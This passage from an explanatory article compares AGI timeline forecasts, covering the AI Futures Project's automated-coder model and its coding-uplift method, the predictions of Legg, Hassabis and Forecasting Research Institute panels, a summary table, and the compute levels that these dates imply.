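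Because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, AI Futures Project later added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the developers prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In Kokotajlo's simplest version, the uplift is now 2, the automated coder arrives when it reaches 20, and the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

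This calculation depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. The wait falls to 13 months if the uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and rises to 3.7 years if it is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound. All three methods gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the settings for all of them and said they might have unconsciously favored their existing views.

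The update also added to the model a simulation of the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI system. This slowed the projected progress after the automated coder arrives and lowered the chance of a very fast acceleration. All the dates are now based on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can, so regulation or a shortage of money would push the dates back.

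### Forecasts that use different definitions

The AI Futures Project defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so an automated coder does not qualify. This standard is stricter than matching skilled people, and other forecasters use different ones.

In November 2026, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent. By minimal AGI, he means an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, sets a higher standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that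 Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports the results. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

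| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Typical human cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | Median 2047 |
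| Experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Definitions explain part of the difference. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The milestones are similar, so the wording alone seems to have moved the median by decades.

Working backwards from the forecast dates shows that the forecasters must also disagree about how much compute AGI needs. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, it will be about 20 times higher by the end of 2027. Legg's forecast would then imply that minimal AGI probably needs less than 20 times the effective compute of today's largest models. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would imply between about 200 and 3,000 times as much as those models.

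The sum for the panels' dates is 25 to 28 orders of magnitude, more than twice the gap to Cotra's evolution anchor. The panelists are unlikely to think AGI needs that much. They probably expect growth to slow well before then, or expect obstacles that more effective compute won't remove, such as a lack of training data for some occupations. Other forecasters have also doubted that progress will accelerate soon. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.
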